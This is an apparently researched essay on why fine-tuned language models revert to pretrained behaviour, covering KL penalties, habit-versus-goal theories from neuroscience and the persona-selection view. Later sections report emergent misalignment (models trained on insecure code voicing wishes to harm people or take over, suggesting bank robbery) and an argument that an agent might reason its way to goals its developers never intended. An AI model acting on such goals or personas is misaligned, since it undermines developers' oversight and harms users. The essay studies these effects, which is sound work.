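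Fine-tuning roughly preserves the pretrained model's odds between two responses only if the difference in their rewards is small compared with β, the weight on the penalty. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, and at β = 0.001 a difference of 0.003 does the same. With a small β, even random errors in a reward model would therefore be enough to outweigh the pretrained model's preferences, but pass-or-fail rewards give every passing response the same score. So the pretrained odds should persist best in models trained on tasks with automatic checks, and only for aspects of behaviour that the checks don't measure.

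All of this describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward in real training runs rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

### A penalty in training is not a cost at run time

In Piray and Daw's theory of the brain, the agent takes account of the penalty whenever it plans, so a change in the rewards changes its plan straight away. In a fine-tuned language model, the penalty applies only during training, when it influences the weights. To produce a token, the finished network passes the text through those weights and samples from the resulting probabilities, without using a reward model, a copy of the default or a penalty.

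Telling an agent that a task is especially important doesn't test this view, because the prompt doesn't change r or β, which only existed in training. Piray and Daw would expect less default behaviour from people who stand to earn more. The agent may well try harder when told the task is important, but because it has learned how to respond to such text, this isn't evidence about a penalty. To vary the reward in known steps, researchers would have to train a separate model for each step.

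Filtering, by contrast, takes extra computation at run time. If a filter accepts one response in ten, the system has to generate ten on average to get one it can use. A filtered base model and a fine-tuned model could produce the same outputs, even though only the filtered model is certain to contain the default. Whether a fine-tuned network also keeps its default somewhere inside depends on its internal workings, which the formula doesn't describe.

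The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. A model's average divergence can be small on those prompts and large on others, because the same weights produce its behaviour everywhere. For an unfamiliar prompt, the formula gives the policy that training would have favoured had it included that prompt. It can't be used to predict whether the network will behave like its default, extend what it learned or do something else.

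Training may not apply the intended penalty. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and a formula that estimates its size correctly can still produce a gradient that moves the weights in the wrong direction. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies several implementations with this fault. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared common versions and found that one faulty version trained stably, while another led to partial or complete collapse at every β tried. The correct version performed best on both the training task and other tasks. The formula for the best policy, used with the β from a published recipe, may therefore not describe the trained model.

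### The few tokens where a model has to leave its default

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, show how a strong penalty can affect training. They trained a small, 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to a certain length while writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add slightly longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

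Before this second stage, a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits solved 98.9% of seven-digit sums, 48.8% of eight-digit sums and no nine-digit sums. Its mistakes on eight-digit sums usually began when it copied the numbers into its working. It had to write a comma after the seventh digit and carry on. Instead, it tended to close the bracket, as it would have done in pretraining, and so treated the number as shorter than it was. Whenever it made this mistake, its final answer was wrong.

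Vassoyan and colleagues call these places critical tokens. The answer's correctness depends on them, and the pretrained model is unusually uncertain about them. On a scale from 0 (every character equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty), the seven-digit model was on average 0.13 less certain at critical tokens than at other tokens. For a model trained on up to three digits, the gap was 0.33.

They then trained the seven-digit model on eight-digit sums with the ordinary KL penalty. At the two critical tokens they highlight, the probability of the right character sometimes rose but often dropped back to where it started. This fairly directly shows a penalty returning a model to its pretrained behaviour when the trained goal required something else, though during training and not in a finished agent.

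To fix this, they weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was uncertain, multiplying it by the model's certainty raised to the power of 150. At a certainty of 0.999 this leaves 86% of the penalty, and at 0.87 it leaves less than a billionth. With this change, the probability of the right character rose and stayed high, and the model learned the longer sums better.

It is unclear how much of this applies to larger models. The penalty was very strong, with a coefficient of 5 against a maximum reward of 1. If we take that coefficient as β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct sum by only exp(1/5), or 1.22, which would raise accuracy from 49% to about 54%. The model's repeated reverting is therefore unsurprising. At β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds by about 22,000. The modified penalty also had only a slight advantage when Vassoyan and colleagues averaged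 over nine runs at each of several settings, and the margins of error were wide. It helps only where the pretrained model is unsure, because a model that is confidently wrong would still incur nearly the full penalty for correcting itself.

More generally, an average over tokens can hide the ones that matter. A model might match its default at almost every token and still behave very differently because a handful of its decisions changed. It could also keep nearly everything it learned in post-training and fail because it reverted to the default at one decision.

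### Developers are shrinking or dropping the penalty

Penalties in current recipes are usually small, and many recipes have none. *ARMOR* treats values of β up to 0.1 as standard. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model for coding and agent tasks, says the model's developers removed the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert says that Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models also have no penalty, and that it is disappearing from recipes for agents in general.

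One reason is that the reward now comes from a program that checks answers, which is much harder to fool than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near text that people have judged. The penalty also slows learning. When *PrAg-PO* (2026) set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for training on mathematics, training took longer to collapse but accuracy was substantially lower. Lambert describes the same trade-off in *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for command-line agents. A small penalty made collapses less severe but reduced the reward, and the final recipe set it to zero.

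Some developers still need the KL penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, and in its tests on a smaller model, the reward crashed without the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training also collapsed easily without the penalty, but a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that value, a departure of 50 nats would lower the reward by only 0.005, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1. That is far too little to make default behaviour worth keeping for its own sake, so the penalty probably helps by keeping training numerically stable.

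Newer recipes for agents limit how far a model moves from its own very recent behaviour. One copy of the model generates text while another learns from it, and the probabilities they assign to the same token can diverge. *Tmax* excludes tokens from training when the two probabilities differ too much. The model can still move far from the base model over many small updates.

### Staying close without a penalty

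Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its base model, even without a KL penalty for departing from it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by imitating example answers or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated tasks. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

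This is because reinforcement learning only reinforces responses that the model already produces. In the coding example, the base model fixes the bug 20% of the time. If training removes the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions, the new policy's divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Imitation can move the model much further from the base model, depending on the examples. If every example included an explanation, perfect imitation would produce a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats.

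Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. Under certain conditions on the policies that the model can represent, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the policy that is closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. As β shrinks towards zero, Korbak and colleagues' formula approaches the same policy. The reweighting view therefore doesn't depend on an explicit penalty, at least in this idealised case.

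Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in that it makes bad responses less likely, which could have explained the result. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions, varying whether the model learned from its own responses and whether it learned from bad ones. Models trained on their own responses stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from bad responses.

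They also built a toy task in which a network labelled images of digits, and any digit of the right parity (even or odd) counted as correct. Here they could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing behaviour. Training the network to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So staying close to the existing behaviour seems to protect old abilities, whatever the training method. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models.

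Training that preserves a model's useful abilities will also preserve unwanted tendencies that the reward ignores, so the agent may fall back on either. In the coding example, imitation could teach the agent to explain its changes, whereas reinforcement learning on test results would leave it explaining a quarter of its fixes.

Large models may not stay so close. The language model in these experiments had already been instruction-tuned, so it stayed close to that version and not necessarily to its base model. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test the largest models, or the methods common in training agents that learn from slightly outdated samples. Small departures can also accumulate. *GLM-5* reports that successive stages of reinforcement learning can gradually erode earlier skills. To recover those skills, its developers added a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier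 versions. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on a series of tasks lost much of its mathematical ability when the researchers removed the part of the method meant to preserve it.

Real training may not keep the base model's proportions either. *ARMOR* found that models can collapse onto a few of the approaches their default allows, because the usual penalty does little to stop a model from dropping the others. Suppose that the coding agent always fixes the bug but never explains. Its divergence is 1.90 nats, only 0.29 more than if it had kept the original mixture, which adds 0.03 to the penalty at β = 0.1. Yet a quarter of the successful behaviour has disappeared, and the divergence in the other direction, from the base model to the agent, is infinite.

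### Closeness doesn't guarantee familiar behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent close to a model of human text may not behave like a person in unfamiliar situations. The model only imitates people, and a careful imitator can't rule out everything that people would never do. If a person never takes some harmful action but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%, the divergence from person to imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

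Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to simpler ones. For each explanation, another makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second explanation keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore switch to seeking reward after such an event while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays within about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, since simple new events keep turning up.

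Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers had found ordinary penalties hard to tune, because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered. So they gave the agent a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

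The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the base model gave a high probability to further silence. The agents therefore used most of their allowance establishing the silence, and continuing it used very little. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's conversations better than those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers fall silent like this even that often.

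This is almost the opposite of fallback. The agent stayed within a tight limit and used that small allowance to reach behaviour that the base model would rarely show unprompted. After that, the behaviour continued mostly because the base model tends to continue patterns.

The theorem is weaker evidence about existing systems than it may seem. It proves that a reward-seeking policy with a small KL penalty exists, but not that training would find it, and it assumes an ideal imitator that is impossible to build. The experiment doesn't show that training would find such a policy either, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A better reward would also have prevented this failure. Cohen and colleagues also describe all leading language models as KL-regularised to a predictive base model, which no longer fits recipes that have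 dropped the penalty. Dropping it hardly answers the objection, though, because the closeness to the base model that Shenfeld and colleagues found doesn't limit what a model does in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious default, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data would give it. If no plausible explanation allows an action, an agent with a finite divergence from this default can't take it. The default's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. When they proposed this, nobody had a practical way to build such a model.

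## The view that habits and goals compete for control

In the reweighting account, training produces a single policy, so the finished model doesn't have to choose between old and new behaviour. Many psychologists think that brains do have to choose, between a process that works out what an action will lead to and one that produces whatever practice has made usual. The two can favour different actions, and arbitration decides which one takes control. If fine-tuned models work this way, they should fall back on pretrained behaviour whenever arbitration gives control to a pretrained habit, and a theory of arbitration should predict when that happens.

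### Control goes to the less uncertain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed the best-known theory in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They assume that the brain has two ways of estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring.

One is planning. A rat that has learned how its cage works can reason that pressing the lever delivers food to a tray, and that entering the tray gets the food. The value of action a in situation s is then

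Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum is over all situations s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. At the end of the chain, the value is what the outcome is worth. If the food becomes disgusting, that final value falls, and the next time the rat plans, the value of pressing falls too.

The other way is caching, in which the brain stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after each experience, using the number stored for whatever situation comes next. The number contains no information about which food produced it, so devaluing the food leaves it unchanged until the rat presses again and experiences the result. Daw and colleagues identify habits with cached values.

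Cached values are updated slowly, because new information about the food has to pass back through the chain one step at a time. Planning uses new information immediately, but a long search takes time and memory, so the brain has to approximate. Daw and colleagues represent the effect of these approximations as random error that builds up with every step of the search.

In their model, each controller keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance. The variance measures how unsure the controller is about an action's average reward, not how much the reward varies from one attempt to the next. If a rat knows that a lever gives a reward with a probability of exactly one half, the lever's value is certain, even though the rat can't predict the result of any single press.

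In the simulations, planning gave more certain estimates than cached values early in training. With long practice, the cached value of pressing the lever became more certain than the planning estimate, which required searching two steps ahead, so the simulated rat kept pressing after devaluation. Planning kept control of entering the tray because that took only one step of search. It also kept control when the rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because the same amount of experience was spread over more actions.

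Rats show the same pattern, although the evidence about the tray is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues use, the effect was significant only when the normal rats were pooled with two groups that had brain lesions. The model is also meant to match which behaviours become habits, not how strong the effects are.

The best evidence for two separate controllers comes from lesions. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press the lever fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation no matter how long they practise. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. A single controller biased towards practised actions would not obviously produce both effects.

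The rule for choosing between the controllers ignores how much their values differ, even though a large difference might be a reason to reconsider. Suppose that planning gives pressing a value of 0, because the food is now poisonous, with a variance of 0.02, while the cached value is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. The agent acts on the cached value because its variance is lower.

### Planning only when it is worth the time

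Planning also takes time, and an agent could be collecting rewards in that time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built their theory on this cost. The agent should work out an action's value by planning only if

expected gain from knowing the value > average reward per second × seconds spent planning

The left side is what decision theorists call the value of perfect information. Knowing an action's true value helps only if it changes what the agent does. That happens if the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the second-best, or if another action turns out to be better than the one that looked best. The gain is the difference in value between the new choice and the old one, averaged over the habit system's distribution of possible values for the action. The agent can calculate this from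 the habit system's estimates, so it can decide whether to plan without planning first.

In an invented example, a rat at a junction can turn right for exactly 8 units of reward or left for an uncertain reward. After little practice, its habit system's estimate for the left arm averages 10, with equal chances of 5 and 15. Two seconds of planning would reveal the left arm's value. If the value were 5, the rat would go right instead and gain 3 units. If it were 15, the rat would go left, as it would have done without planning, and gain nothing. The expected gain from planning is therefore 1.5 units.

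| Situation | Left arm may be worth | Expected gain | Reward lost by planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice, 0.5 units a second | 5 or 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Plan |
| Little practice, 1 unit a second | 5 or 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Act from habit |
| Long practice, 0.5 units a second | 9 or 11 | 0 | 1.0 | Act from habit |

After long practice, the rat still doesn't know the left arm's exact value, but no value that it considers possible would change its choice.

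Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation test after 40 and after 240 training trials. After 40, the agent was still planning, and its tendency to press fell immediately to 50%, the same as for the alternative. After 240, it had stopped planning and kept pressing at first. Its average reward fell while no food arrived, so it lost less reward by taking time to plan. Its habitual estimates of the two actions also moved closer together, which increased the potential benefit of planning. Eventually it started planning again. The theory therefore predicts that an overtrained animal will hesitate some time after devaluation, not immediately.

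Real rats seem to deliberate less as they practise. At a junction in a maze, they often pause and look back and forth between the arms before choosing, and they do this much less after extensive training. People's reaction times match the simulation less closely. Before practice, both people and the simulated agent take longer to respond when they have more options, but the agent's delay grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas people's grows with the logarithm of that number.

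The two theories also disagree about when practice produces a habit. In an experiment with two levers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution, rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Keramati and colleagues argue that the two foods were about equally attractive, so even a small error in estimating their values could change the choice, and planning remained worthwhile. They would expect a habit to form if one food were much better. In Daw and colleagues' theory, only the uncertainty of each estimate matters, so the relative value of the foods should make no difference. Repeating the experiment with unequal rewards could test these predictions.

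### Habits without values

Both theories treat a habit as a stored estimate of reward. Some psychologists object that this isn't what a habit is. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that learning of this kind depends entirely on the value of outcomes, so it can't capture behaviour that doesn't depend on outcomes. Defenders reply that these stored estimates share the main features of habits. As *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out, in both accounts people respond according to past rewards and not their current goals.

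The objection has an old precedent in the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of exercise, by which people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded. Thorndike also proposed the law of effect, by which rewarded actions become more likely. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes both laws and notes that the law of exercise is much less well known.

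Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig turned this idea into a model in 2019. Each action in each situation has a habit strength H, and after every choice the strengths change by

H(new) = H(old) + α × (A − H(old))

where A is 1 for the action that the agent took and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same equation and points out that it makes habits grow quickly at first and then level off, as people's own reports of their habits do.

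*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* uses a version of the rule in which two actions start at a strength of 0.5. If α is 0.1 and the agent takes the same action every time, that action's strength rises to 0.55 after one choice, 0.83 after ten and 0.94 after twenty, regardless of reward. After twenty choices, the other action's strength has fallen to 0.06.

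This makes it easy to explain why devaluing an outcome, or breaking its link to the action, leaves a strong habit in place. Miller and colleagues also reproduced the effect of reward schedules on how quickly habits form, as well as the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice in tasks where doing so brings no benefit. But a habit of this kind can't identify which actions bring reward, so something else has to choose the useful action often enough for repetition to strengthen it. In their model, a goal-directed controller does this. Piray and Daw's learned default policy, which gradually shifts towards whatever the agent does, works in much the same way.

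Cached values and habit strengths usually favour the same action, because people repeat actions that are rewarded. They differ when an action is common but poorly rewarded, or rare but well rewarded. Once rewards stop, each press lowers the cached value of pressing. Habit strength follows the repetition rule, so each press still makes the next more likely, and the goal-directed controller has to intervene to end the pressing.

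Evidence is growing that repetition forms habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* compared models of people's choices and found that habits, which in this experiment were whole sequences of actions, depended on repetition alone and grew stronger with more of it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a possible mechanism, a dopamine signal called an action prediction error that reflects how unexpected an action was. Neuroscientists usually interpret dopamine as a signal that a reward was better or worse than expected. The term A − H in the repetition rule is an action prediction error.

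### Habit and goal in one network

In a third approach, the controllers work together instead of taking turns. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) built a simulated robot whose actions depend on an internal "intention", a set of four numbers. The robot calculates a habitual intention from what it has seen so far, and a goal-directed intention from the same information plus a picture of the target view. The same network turns both intentions into movement.

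To find the goal-directed intention, the robot tries to minimise

prediction error + D(goal-directed intention ‖ habitual intention)

The prediction error is small if the robot expects the intention to produce the scene in the picture. The second term is the KL divergence, with the habit as the default, so planning in this model is related to KL control. The divergence narrows the search because the robot first considers intentions close to its usual behaviour.

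The robot then averages the two intentions, weighting each by one over its variance, and acts on the result. Suppose that 0 means turning left and 1 means turning right, that the habitual intention is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the goal-directed intention is 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The weights are 4 and 1, so the average is 0.2, and the robot mostly follows its habit. With the standard deviations swapped, the average is 0.8. The robot stops planning early if the combined intention is precise enough, which is why a practised robot spends less time planning. In *Simplicity versus adaptability*, an article from OIST, where some of the team worked, Han explains the shift to habit as a preference for certainty.

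Han and colleagues trained robots to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, then made that exit worthless and changed the goal picture to the right exit. Robots that had practised for 40,000 or 80,000 steps before the change often switched to the right exit within their first two attempts. Far fewer did so after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some headed left and then turned round.

When learning continued, the robots with the most practice also took longest to recover. Their habitual intentions became more uncertain than those of less practised robots, so they relied more on the goal-directed system, but that system was also slow to adjust. Han and colleagues suggest that the divergence term had kept it close to the old habit. In this model, habit affects an action both by limiting the plan and by contributing to the average, so slow change alone doesn't show that habit is in control.

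The model also handled some goals that its training had never included, such as seeing as much red as possible. But these goals were roughly within the range of what the robots already did. A robot may be unable to reach places where it never goes by habit. Han and colleagues give the example of a player who needs to lose on purpose to a weaker opponent. An agent that needs to act very differently from its default might therefore fail, even if it has understood the goal, because its planning starts too close to the default.

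### Is pretraining a habit?

None of these theories is about language models, so everything in this part is inference from their equations.

Pretraining looks much more like repetition than like caching. Suppose that the model gives each possible next token a probability p, calculated from a score, and that the document then continues with some particular token. If training could adjust the scores directly, the change in each score would be

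step size × (A − p)

where A is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others. This is the repetition rule with probabilities in place of habit strengths. In practice, training adjusts weights that many situations share, so practice in one situation also changes behaviour in others. But no reward enters the calculation, and the model doesn't learn how well anything turned out for the person who wrote the text.

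The default should therefore follow what is common in the data rather than what works. If most programmers in the pretraining data submit their code without testing it, a base model playing a programmer will tend to do so too, even if the few who tested got better results, whereas an agent with cached values would favour testing. *Foom & Doom 2* makes a similar but stronger claim, attributing 99% of what language models produce to what people would produce in similar circumstances rather than to an explicit plan. That seems reasonable for base models but overstated for agents that have since had long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks.

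Post-training fits the comparison less well. Imitating examples is still repetition, but with new material. A basic form of reinforcement learning multiplies the same expression by how much better than expected the response scored, which is closer to Thorndike's law of effect. This isn't quite caching either, because the finished model still stores a tendency to act and not necessarily an estimate of reward. Post-training can therefore build habits of its own. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, longer fine-tuning made agents more likely to take a recorded action after their task had changed, as the repetition rule would predict for imitated actions.

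Calling the pretrained default a habit has two problems, though. A person's habits come from that person's own actions, whereas a base model learns from other people's. More seriously, although the model acquires its default in a habit-like way, the resulting behaviour can respond to goals. If a character in a story learns that the soup is poisoned, a good prediction of the next sentence is that the character puts the spoon down. The predicted behaviour changes when the outcome loses its value, so it passes a kind of devaluation test, even though the training that produced it involved no reward.

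### What would arbitrate in a model?

In a language model, the obvious candidates for the two controllers are answering immediately and reasoning in writing first. But the same weights produce both, token by token, and the written reasoning can itself be a practised routine. In a rat's brain, by contrast, damage can remove one controller and spare the other. Han and colleagues' robot is more like a language model because its habits and goals share a network, but it searches for an intention each time it acts, and an ordinary language model has no separate search of that kind.

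Arbitration also needs an estimate of how reliable each controller is. A model's token probabilities might provide one, since Vassoyan and colleagues found that their small model was less certain at the tokens where it tended to go wrong. However, those probabilities mix two things that Daw and colleagues keep separate. A model may split its probability evenly between "big" and "large" because either word would do, not because it is uncertain which is better. It may also assign high probability to what people usually write when that would be a mistake. Training could have taught models to reason for longer when a quick answer is likely to be wrong, but it is unclear whether they calculate anything like the variance of a value, and whether such a calculation determines when a habit takes over.

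Daw and colleagues predict that unexpected changes in a task will favour planning, because the agent then has little relevant experience and planning makes better use of it. An agent built on their theory should therefore rely less on its default when inputs are unfamiliar, whereas people usually fear that fine-tuned models will rely on it more. The prediction holds only if the habit's uncertainty rises when the situation changes. If a network were wrong about new inputs but had low uncertainty, the habit would stay in control when planning would help most.

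Instructions raise a similar difficulty for the rule about planning time. Keramati and colleagues assume that planning gives perfect information, but they acknowledge that verbal instructions can break this assumption by changing how accurate the planner is without changing the habit system's estimates. Language agents receive most of their tasks through instructions. If an agent followed this rule and a user replaced its task, the calculated gain from thinking would stay at zero, because the agent's practised estimates would be as narrow as before. The agent would then carry on with the old task, as Liu and colleagues' agents sometimes did. However, nobody has shown that those agents perform any such calculation, and training on recorded actions is a simpler explanation.

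### Could deliberation change the goal?

In all of these theories, deliberate control serves the agent's goals at least as well as habit does. Some writers on AI alignment worry about the opposite case, in which a model starts reasoning about its own goals and concludes that they differ from what its developers intended.

The argument starts with an agent doing ordinary work, such as sorting product reviews. The agent has to remember that it is sorting them to find out whether the product is any good, and that it is doing so because the user asked. A capable agent will often check its subgoals in this way, and nothing obvious stops it from also asking why it does what users ask. Until then, it has followed requests much as people follow a routine, without ever deciding to. Asking the question moves it from habitual to deliberate control, and in people this shift can greatly change behaviour.

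The model's conclusions about its goals would be hard to predict, because it has to infer them from its own tendencies, and many different goals fit the same tendencies. It might decide that it had never followed users, only suggestions that appeared earlier in the text, in which case it could write the suggestions itself. It might also reason about what its values would imply if it were in charge of the world, a situation far from anything in its training. If it can store memories, one such conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards. Training on long tasks discourages a model from abandoning its task, but this pressure fades once the model stops doing so in training, so the model may not learn to resist stronger temptations later.

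One objection is that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide not to be. Developers have also trained models very heavily to follow instructions, which may fix that tendency more firmly than any particular thought is fixed in a human mind. A reply is that hunger strikers act against a basic drive, sometimes until they die, because of a goal they reached by reasoning. They still feel hungry, but hunger no longer controls what they do. This is a fair answer about behaviour, but it also shows how rare such a change is in people and how much suffering it can involve.

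Another objection is that a model might not weigh up its goals at all. It could instead come to interpret them differently as its context changes, in something like a sudden realisation, and preventing explicit reasoning about goals wouldn't stop that. A more optimistic response is that future models will behave much like present ones, though better on average and with more worrying edge cases, and that there will be no sudden shift.

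The dual-controller theories support this argument less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Daw and colleagues stress that both of their controllers pursue the same ends. Planning corrects an outdated cached value, but it does not determine what the food is worth, so more searching would not lead the rat to discover that it had wanted something else. The argument therefore needs the further premise that a model has no settled goal apart from its own account of what it is trying to do, so that revising the account changes the goal. That might be true of language models, whose written reasoning influences what they do next. But no experiment had directly tested the argument when it appeared in 2025. Even if the argument is right, the result would count as fallback only if the new goal matched something the base model already tended to do.

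## The view that post-training selects a character, and the view that it builds new drives

Theories of habit assume that an agent falls back on an action or routine that practice has made usual. Two views of fine-tuned models conflict with this assumption. On the first, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects one of them, so a lapse is a switch to another character. On the second, long reinforcement learning gives a model drives that the base model lacked, and an agent under strain returns to whatever behaviour earned reward in training.

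### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues call the first view the persona selection model. Post-training consists largely of conversations between a user and one character, the Assistant. On their account, it refines the model's representation of the Assistant. Users of the finished product mostly interact with that character.

The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. The model starts with probabilities for the kinds of character that the Assistant might be, and each training example changes them by Bayes' rule:

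P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character)

Suppose the training data consists of code with security holes. Suppose also that, given an ordinary request, a competent, well-meaning assistant would write such code 1% of the time, a careless assistant 10% and a malicious assistant 40%.

| The Assistant is | Before training | After one insecure example | After two | After two, if users had asked for insecure code |
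|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 41% | 3% | 90% |
| Careless | 9% | 41% | 35% | 9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 18% | 62% | 1% |

The last column has the same code as the column before it. But if all three characters would comply equally often with a request for insecure code, complying is no evidence of which one is writing.

Real models don't change this fast, and Marks and colleagues think strict conditioning is too strong a claim for the evidence. But the example shows how this view differs from the reweighting view. Korbak and colleagues also compare training to Bayes' rule, but their prior is over responses to a given prompt, so it doesn't predict behaviour on prompts outside the training data. If the prior is over characters, an example about code can change the model's behaviour on any topic where those characters would behave differently from one another.

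### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The persona view explains all three results in the same way, since someone who shows the trained behaviour is more likely to show the other behaviour too.

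Inoculation prompting is a closer test of this explanation. Researchers train on the same insecure code but rewrite the users' prompts to ask for it, as in the last column of the table, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The model may have learned only to write insecure code on request, which requires no theory of character. That would explain why the inoculated model behaves well elsewhere, but not why training on insecure code that users didn't ask for leads a model to talk of harming people.

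Statements about the Assistant can also change its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Habit doesn't obviously explain this, because the training had included no demonstrations of the behaviour.

OpenAI's researchers looked for the bad character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable people, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned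 models. The reduction was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code but smaller in one trained on bad legal information.

So the feature probably helps to cause the misbehaviour. It is less clear whether all of the misbehaviour comes from pretraining, because the researchers trained their autoencoder on the base model, which suited it to finding features that already existed there. Marks and colleagues have a similar worry about interpretability research in general, because the features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to understand than any it learns later.

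### What a change of character would look like

If an agent lapses by changing character, its new behaviour should be coherent, because a character has aims and acts on them. A swindler who discovers that the money is fake loses interest in it, and a model playing a swindler should do the same. A rat acting out of habit, by contrast, keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

The behaviour should also resemble something in the pretraining text. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong information or vulnerable code. In its reasoning afterwards, the model occasionally described its role as a "bad boy persona" instead of ChatGPT. In another test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished remark about hiding a secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips,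 the standard goal of the AI in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

A little more training can reverse misalignment. OpenAI's researchers took the version of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, none of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. We would expect this if the well-behaved character was still available, though it doesn't show where in the network that character was.

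By the strict definition, emergent misalignment isn't fallback. The default is the base model's behaviour, which is a mixture of all the characters who might plausibly be speaking. The villain is only one of them, and an agent that plays it consistently may be further from this mixture than a well-behaved agent is. New training made the villain likely, though the character was already available from pretraining. A lapse can also involve no character, as when Claude Opus 4.5 received a template placeholder and continued a Python script.

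### Operating system, router or shoggoth?

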